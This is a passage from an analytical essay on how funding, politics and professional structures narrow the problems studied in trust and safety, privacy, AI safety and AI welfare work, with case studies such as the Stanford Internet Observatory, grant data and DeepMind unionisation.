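The abuse itself continued. X stopped using an outside company's tool for detecting child sexual abuse material and said it would rely on its own technology. NBC then found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material on the site.

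Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners for *The end of trust and safety?* about how upheaval in the field had affected their work. The practitioners described layoffs, reorganised teams and narrower duties, which they blamed on political pressure and executives' changing priorities. One, talking about elections, suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Another argued that safety still paid for itself because Coca-Cola won't advertise next to white supremacist posts.

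X and Meta provide a small test of that argument. If advertisers were the real clients for this work, a platform that abandoned it should have lost them for good. X lost advertisers and revenue after its cuts, but by mid-2025 there was some evidence that advertisers were returning. Meta's share price reached a record high after it loosened its rules on hate speech. Advertisers' money seems to have protected moderation less than practitioners hoped.

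The interviews by Moran and colleagues suggest that people went on caring about problems their employers had dropped. They had few ways to act on that concern. Platformer notes that the whole industry may be shrinking, and that the large platforms had adopted similar policies on speech, so someone who left one company in protest might find the next one no different. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these experiences were, and the study did not measure how people spent their time before and after the cuts.

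Layoffs are weak evidence that money determines which problems people work on, because in a company the same people decide what matters and what to pay for. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that moderators can't continue working on a problem on their own, since they lose access to the posts when they are dismissed, whereas a dismissed philosopher can finish a paper at home.

### One centre, two problems

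The Stanford Internet Observatory comes closest to a real experiment. Its work included tracking false rumours about American elections and studying child sexual abuse online. The election research led to lawsuits, a congressional investigation and heavy legal costs. Stanford wound the observatory down in 2024. The university denied that it had given in to outside pressure and said that the founding grants were running out.

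Stanford dropped the election research and kept the work on child safety. The difference between the two problems was the support each could attract. Almost no politician objects to research on child abuse, whereas powerful people had come to oppose research on election rumours. There were still as many rumours to study, since 2024 was a presidential election year, and the observatory's methods still worked.

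The field's other institutions carried on. The programme of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Trust & Safety Research Conference 2025* (2025) includes sessions on AI companions, safety in search engines and auditing algorithms. A visitor could have attended without noticing that anything was missing, which is one reason the problems a field has lost are hard to spot.

The researchers were harder to redirect than the centre. Renée DiResta, who had led much of the election research, moved to Georgetown University and kept writing about online rumours and propaganda. The observatory's partners at the University of Washington continued to track rumours through the 2024 election. Given Myers's results, we would expect this of established researchers. Students who had not yet chosen a topic may have reacted differently, but nobody records the dissertation topics that students decide against.

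There is strong evidence that one centre dropped a problem from its agenda because it lost support. It is less clear how much of that loss was about money, since the grants, the legal bills and the politics all pushed in the same direction.

### Cancelled grants and refused visas

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, because the new government regarded efforts to combat it as a threat to free speech. The cuts affected many universities at once, and the amount of misinformation did not fall that month. They could therefore in time become the best test of whether money causes researchers' choice of problems or follows it.

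It is too early for results, because researchers who have already collected their data can keep publishing from it for years after their projects end. A search for the word "misinformation" could also show a decline that didn't happen, since a researcher who wants to keep working on the topic might describe it in a proposal as "scams" or "trust in institutions". Anyone who runs this test will have to read the papers, and compare researchers who lost their grants with similar ones who kept theirs.

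The visa limits make renaming even more attractive. In a December 2025 cable about H-1B visas, which allow American companies to hire skilled foreigners, the State Department told consular staff to search applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work in areas such as content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. Staff were to try to refuse anyone who had helped to censor Americans. Much of the work in those areas has little to do with political speech, but someone who removes fraudulent advertisements could still reasonably worry about having the words "online safety" on a CV.

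Any effect of the policy will probably show first in job titles and in where people choose to work. A company could move a team to Dublin and keep the same list of problems. Nothing yet shows that the limits have changed which kinds of abuse companies work on.

### From safety to security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to work on criminal misuse of AI. The institute's chair responded that security had been its focus from the start.

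If the chair was right, the new name mostly described existing work. The institute had been testing models' ability to help with cyberattacks since its early days, and by April 2026 it was reporting on a model that could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The later work may not be a result of the new remit, because models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, and an institute with the old name would also have had good reason to study them.

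The statement about bias is more revealing, because discrimination by AI had not become rarer. Staff who wanted to study it now had an official reason not to. Showing that the remit made a difference would require comparing how many people at the institute worked on bias before and after February 2025. If almost no one did in either period, the government ruled out work the institute was hardly doing.

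### Grants and papers out of step

One attempt to compare money with research across all of AI safety is a 2026 dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Its compiler sorted the events into 18 directions, including interpretability, governance and evaluations, and linked each to a primary source. The compiler separately counted papers on 23 directions by searching a preprint server for keywords in titles and abstracts.

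If grants came first and research followed, the directions with the most grant money should tend to have the most papers, perhaps a year or two later. The dataset compares the two like this:

gap = papers in a direction / (grants to it × the field's average number of papers per dollar)

A research direction with as many papers as its grants would predict has a gap of 1. Interpretability has a gap of about 37. The dataset includes only about $1 million in grants for it, but the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Papers on human feedback and related training methods rose from 25 to 1,777 over the same years, though the dataset lists no grants for that direction.

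In other research areas, funding came before the papers or grew faster than they did. Recorded grants for AI governance grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, faster than the number of papers on it. Grants for AI control began in 2021, before there were many papers on it. Evaluations had almost no recorded grants before 2024, then received nearly $97 million, about two-thirds of it from the budgets of three government bodies.

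Beliefs about what would work sometimes mattered more than money or jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave. In 2024 it shifted from technical research to communications and policy because its leaders no longer expected such research to succeed in time. The problem was still unsolved, and the decision was not forced by a donor's collapse.

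The figures are rough. The grants add up to $764 million, but this total mixes money donors paid out with budgets governments only announced, and $84 million of it is not tied to a particular direction. A general grant to an organisation that does some interpretability would not show up under interpretability. The compiler recorded recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so the number of events is a poor guide to how active the field was. Keyword searches also find papers barely related to safety, and they count some papers under several directions. When the compiler counted each safety paper only once, the total still grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, from 351 to 3,813.

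Even errors of that size could hardly turn a gap of 37 into a gap of 1, so the dataset is good evidence against the simple story that grants come first and papers follow. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that jobs come first, because it leaves out what AI companies pay their own researchers. Human feedback makes chatbots easier to sell, and interpretability was the second most common topic in the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. A direction that appears to have few grants may have had plenty of money for salaries. The dataset also leaves out venture capital, including $50 million for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

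Finding out whether those salaries came before or after the interest in interpretability would require yearly counts of each company's interpretability staff, starting before 2020, which only the companies have.

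## Can a field professionalise without narrowing its questions?

AI ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety are only partly professions, because they have no licences or binding codes. Perhaps they neglect some problems because they have professionalised too little. A stronger profession might let its members pursue problems that their employers would rather ignore.

### The case for a stronger profession

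A trust and safety manager who objects to a product launch has to persuade executives that safety is worth the cost, because the manager can't point to a duty that every company recognises, as a doctor who refuses to falsify a patient's record can in any hospital. In *Advancing Trust & Safety*, a report for the children's rights organisation 5Rights, Alexandra Evans (2025) proposes giving trust and safety staff a formal duty to users and society, even against their employer's business interests, and the power to delay, halt or withdraw a product. Companies would also have to record in writing any safety advice that their leaders rejected. The record would cost little, and executives could no longer claim after a scandal that nobody had warned them.

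Staff with such powers might well raise problems sooner. Jeff Allen, who worked on Facebook's integrity teams, told Jackson in an interview (*Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, 2025) that a few employees have usually been arguing about a problem long before bad publicity makes the company act on it.

Shared standards would help researchers build on each other's work. If two platforms define harassment differently, and a method that worked on one seems to fail on the other, a researcher can't tell whether the method failed or the difference in definitions explains the result.

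A code of ethics is weaker without a licence behind it. Britain's consortium is writing a voluntary code for AI assurance. Auditors will be able to cite it when they argue with a client, but the client will still be free to hire a more lenient auditor. A duty to act in society's best interests is also about as vague as the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination, and employers largely decided what that ban meant.

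Associations don't always support members who dissent, either. Alex Turner, who opposed Google's Pentagon deal while a researcher at DeepMind, wanted to mobilise prominent researchers at the conference of IASEAI, the association that AI safety and AI ethics share. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which gives only one side of the dispute, Turner titled one section "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI".

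### Two accounts of privacy officers

Corporate privacy work is the closest precedent, because it grew from almost nothing into a profession in about twenty years. In a 1994 study of seven American companies, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that few paid any attention to privacy and some ignored their own policies. By the 2010s many large companies had a chief privacy officer, often a senior executive.

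For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. They later extended the work to four European countries. The American leaders treated the law as a minimum and tried to work out what customers would expect. The strongest of them had access to the board and placed privacy staff inside the teams that built products.

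Bamberger and Mulligan cited Yahoo as an example to the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that led to the imprisonment of the journalist Shi Tao. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customers' data. The law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money. The public outcry over Shi Tao may also have made executives more careful, so the example can't show how much the staff achieved on their own.

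Ari Waldman, who later wrote about trust and safety with Danielle Citron, talked to people in less senior roles. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) reported that many engineers thought privacy meant encryption or giving users a notice. Few remembered ever discussing their work one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy professional. A partner at a law firm told Waldman that "privacy is whatever the law says it is".

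Waldman broadened the argument in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), which held that companies were treating training courses, audits and paper trails as privacy, much as the employers Edelman studied had treated complaint procedures as fairness. A privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) said it was wrong to conclude that privacy assessments don't work. Waldman's 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, describes how companies restrain privacy staff. According to Paul Ohm's review in Jotwell, one "trap" is that staff object only to the worst plans because they fear managers will otherwise stop inviting them to meetings.

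| | Study of privacy leaders | Study of engineers, 2018 | Study of companies, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Leading privacy officers, plus engineers, regulators and others | Nearly 80 technologists and 14 lawyers at private firms | Engineers and privacy professionals |
| Method | Over 100 interviews in five countries | Interviews over 16 months in the US, about a third of them through referrals | 125 interviews over four years, plus observation of design meetings |
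| Finding | Strong officers in the US and Germany, box-ticking in France and Spain | A narrow idea of privacy among the people who build products | Companies turn privacy work to their own ends |

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Bamberger and Mulligan's findings and Waldman's conflict less than they seem to. A privacy officer can have a broad idea of privacy that never reaches the engineers. Waldman wrote in 2018 that his findings did not challenge Bamberger and Mulligan's account, but raised doubts about whether companies had fully put the officers' ideas into practice. The samples also differ. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately looked for the best officers and still found box-ticking in two countries. Waldman did not claim that the engineers were typical.

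Waldman told Jackson that a broad aim can narrow as it passes down from one person to the next, and compared the process to a game of telephone. In an invented example, a law requires companies to respect users' privacy. A lawyer turns this into a policy that users must know what data the company collects, a manager plans a notice, and an engineer builds a pop-up that most people will close without reading. Nobody has disobeyed, but the company collects as much data as before.

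Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman mainly about what to do. They regard professionalism as "an immensely valuable regulatory strategy", while Waldman told TeachPrivacy that relying on companies' internal programmes is itself a flawed approach, because companies co-opt even privacy staff who care. Interviews can't settle this. A better test would compare how much personal data similar products collect at companies with strong and weak privacy officers, and track how that changes when a company appoints a stronger one.

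Both sides found that outside enforcement helped. Some of Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees had their jobs because the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection regulator, had taken action against their employers. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their designs. Safety staff seem to want such backing. Allen told Jackson that 84% of surveyed members of the Integrity Institute, which represents trust and safety professionals, wanted more regulation of social media.

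The privacy profession's range of questions has widened among senior officers but narrowed among staff below them. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that privacy officers were taking on fairness, autonomy and data ethics, which suggests that a profession secure in its position can take on new problems. Meanwhile, many of the engineers Waldman met thought that even privacy was outside their job.

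### Money for unfashionable problems

A funder could reserve part of its budget for problems that few people study, so that researchers on popular topics don't win every grant just because they have published the most. It would also have to give less weight to applicants' publication records, or the same researchers would win the reserved money too.

The Human Genome Project reserved money for ethics, but the scholars it paid depended on the project they might have wanted to question. Money for studying whether to build a technology should therefore come from someone who doesn't profit from the technology.

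If a donor who gives $10 million a year reserved 5% for neglected problems, the $500,000 would buy about 3,300 hours of research at $150 an hour, or roughly two people's work for a year. Many neglected problems are neglected for good reasons, so the donor would have to accept that most of these grants would probably produce little. Researchers would also take a risk, because a newcomer who spends a year on an unfashionable problem may find that nobody is hiring people who study it. Longer grants would reduce that risk, but the same money would fund fewer people.

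### More than one funder

Having several funders protects a field against one donor's blind spots. If each of *n* funders independently rejects a project with probability *q*, the chance that at least one accepts it is

P = 1 − qⁿ

If each funder has a 90% chance of rejecting a good but unfashionable project, the project has a 10% chance of being funded when there is one funder, 41% when there are five and 65% when there are ten, provided they decide independently. If all ten rely on the same adviser, the chance falls back to 10%.

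So how funders make decisions matters, as well as how many there are. Ten foundations have created Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million fund that had announced more than $18 million in grants by May 2026, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*. A pooled fund can pay for larger projects and saves applicants from writing ten proposals. But if one committee makes all the decisions, an unusual project gets one chance at funding when it might have had ten. The fund could still make the whole field more varied if its members' priorities differ from those of AI safety's main donors.

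The same arithmetic also helps bad projects. A proposal that nine funders were right to reject needs only one more to make a mistake.

### A union for safety staff

Citron and Waldman suggest an independent union that would help privacy professionals negotiate job security, and a similar one for trust and safety staff. An employer would find it harder to ignore or dismiss a whole department than one person who keeps raising an unwelcome problem.

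Google DeepMind's London staff are trying something close to this. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. In May 2026 two unions asked the company to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 employees (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind declined but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

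The organisers want the right to refuse work they object to ethically, such as technology that lets armies automate killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based partly on interviews with organisers, reports that DeepMind says employees can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If the company is right, staff could win a union and still have no say in what they build, unless DeepMind agreed to bargain over more than the law requires.

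For now, an employee who objects may have little choice but to resign. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over DeepMind's military contracts. Liguori also published an employment agreement that barred researchers for life from criticising the company, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now intends to change it. Her protest had some effect, but it also left the company with one fewer internal critic.

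Organising is riskier for people who are easier to replace. Steinhorn points out that DeepMind struggles to replace its researchers, whereas Daniel Motaung, who moderated content for Facebook, lost his job after starting a union drive in 2019, according to OnLabor (2023). *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) reports that labour organisers in American technology companies described retaliation, conflict with colleagues and burnout. Jackson likes Citron and Waldman's idea but doubts that it can succeed soon in the United States, where technology executives have campaigned to weaken the federal labour board. British law is moving the other way. Google is letting the union Prospect recruit in its UK offices because of a new right of access to workplaces, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

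A union also represents its members, whose interests may differ from those of users. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* concentrates on the psychological harm that moderators suffer at work. That harm is serious, and moderators have good reason to put it first, but a union could improve their conditions without adding any of the users' problems to those the field recognises.

### Asking what the public values

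John Evans proposes that bioethicists use social science to find out what the public values, then advise officials on policies that fit those values. This would make it harder for professionals to present their own short list of principles as everyone's.

The technology industry holds many untested beliefs about the public. In an interview with Waldman, a former Facebook technologist said of targeted advertising, "People love it." Researchers could survey people to test that claim and to find out how they feel about the tracking that makes the adverts possible.

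American privacy regulation is a partial precedent. The Federal Trade Commission took account of what consumers expected, so privacy officers had to keep asking what people would find acceptable. This helped keep the definition of privacy open. But expectations can fall as people get used to surveillance, and a regulator that follows them may approve what companies have already made normal.

Good surveys take time and money, and a small change of wording can change the answers. Surveys are also a poor way to discover harms people haven't noticed, such as a gradual loss of skill. A majority may care little about an injury to a minority. Ethicists would still need to argue about such cases and say openly when their advice goes beyond what the public believes.

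### Seats for the people affected

Another proposal would let people who may suffer a harm, such as the residents who sampled the air near refineries, help decide what researchers study.

In trust and safety, victims of abuse have had more influence through publicity than through committees. Citron told Jackson that platforms began spending far more on moderation around 2014, after film stars and women in gaming had spoken publicly about abuse and advertisers had complained. Citron also served on a platform's outside safety council until the company dismissed the council's members.

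A seat would therefore be worth more if it came with a fixed term and a vote on part of the budget. Organisations would have to pay the members, or only people with spare time could serve. Even then, a few representatives can't speak for everyone. This remedy works best for harms whose victims know they are affected, and nobody can easily represent future generations.

### A public body to oversee auditors

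An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to choose lenient tests. A public body could inspect the auditors' work, set rules on independence and penalise those who break them. According to ZDNET's review of *Industry Unbound*, Waldman suggests that privacy law could borrow from securities law, which sets standards for independent audits and their oversight. The United States created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron.

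Accounting had agreed standards long before that board existed, while AI auditing has few. An overseer created early might have to enforce weak tests, and auditors would then have less reason to try better ones. Its inspectors could also check an AI audit only against the harms listed in the standard. Oversight would make audits more honest, but it wouldn't add harms to the list unless the overseer also had to review it. A government could use that review to remove harms. Britain has already told its AI Security Institute not to focus on bias.

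### AI welfare tries to avoid AI safety's mistakes

AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so. The field is now receiving its first large grants. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures offered research fellowships, grants for people changing careers and money for applied projects, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities*.

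That October, a member of the effective altruism community who was planning to start a field-building organisation asked which of AI safety's mistakes the new field should avoid. The post, *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (guneyulasturker, 2025), gave one example: AI safety's training programmes had focused too much on producing researchers.

Someone replying to guneyulasturker complained that people in both fields assume any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. Developers might be able to organise intelligence differently, in systems that are safer and perhaps incapable of suffering. If that criticism is right, researchers could spend years on how to treat animal-like systems and hardly ask whether anyone needs to build them.

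*Digital minds* warns against copying the cautious approach of animal welfare. People could do harm by denying rights to an AI system that can suffer, but also by giving rights to one that can't. A field that recruits mainly people who worry about wrongly denying rights may overlook the harm of wrongly granting them.

The funders have, to some extent, kept the field from becoming purely technical. They considered fellowship applications from exceptional legal scholars and applied social scientists as well as technical researchers, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Longview says in its *Request for Proposals* that it is currently more interested in people who approach the subject sensibly than in advocacy for one viewpoint. People in the field also count communications, company policy, governance and forecasting as part of the work, as the list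 in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* shows. The person who wrote the October post applied for money to found an organisation, received a career transition grant instead, and later joined an existing group.

It is less clear that the field has several independent funders. The three donors worked together on the 2025 programme, and The Navigation Fund has since passed its part to another institute. Longview's 2026 call for proposals, described in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, sets out more specific technical directions than before, which helps applicants but also lets the funder make more of the choices. In the interviews for *Digital minds governance*, every expert who discussed research funding wanted more of it, as experts in almost any field would. Reserving some fellowships for people who doubt that AI systems can be conscious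 would be a cheap way to guard against both mistakes.

AI companies are already an audience for this work. In Anthropic's report on Claude 4, 22 of the 123 pages discuss whether the model might matter morally. If the field develops as bioethics did, its researchers may soon find it easier to get a hearing for measures a company can adopt, such as preserving the files of retired models, than for the question of whether to create possibly conscious systems at all.

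### When narrowing is a fair price

Anyone who wants to finish a piece of work has to narrow its questions somewhat. An engineer who thinks privacy means encryption has a narrow idea of privacy, but encryption still protects people's messages from thieves.

This defence is strongest when somebody else is considering the wider question and has the power to act on it. Encryption doesn't protect users from the company that holds their data, so a legislature or regulator has to decide how much the company may collect. Waldman thinks some technologies, such as face recognition, need outright bans because no adjustment would make them harmless. A compliance team can't ban a technology, and there is nothing wrong with it doing a smaller job if legislators are willing to consider a ban.

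The defence is weaker in a young field, where people don't yet know which harms will matter. Hospital ethicists can work from a settled list because they have seen thousands of similar cases. AI welfare researchers don't know whether the beings they hope to protect exist, so a fixed list would save them little time and could commit them to the wrong problem.

Narrowing also does more damage when a company presents its answer to a narrow question as an answer to the broader one. If it cites its encryption as proof that it respects privacy, and regulators accept this, they may never ask why it collects so much data.
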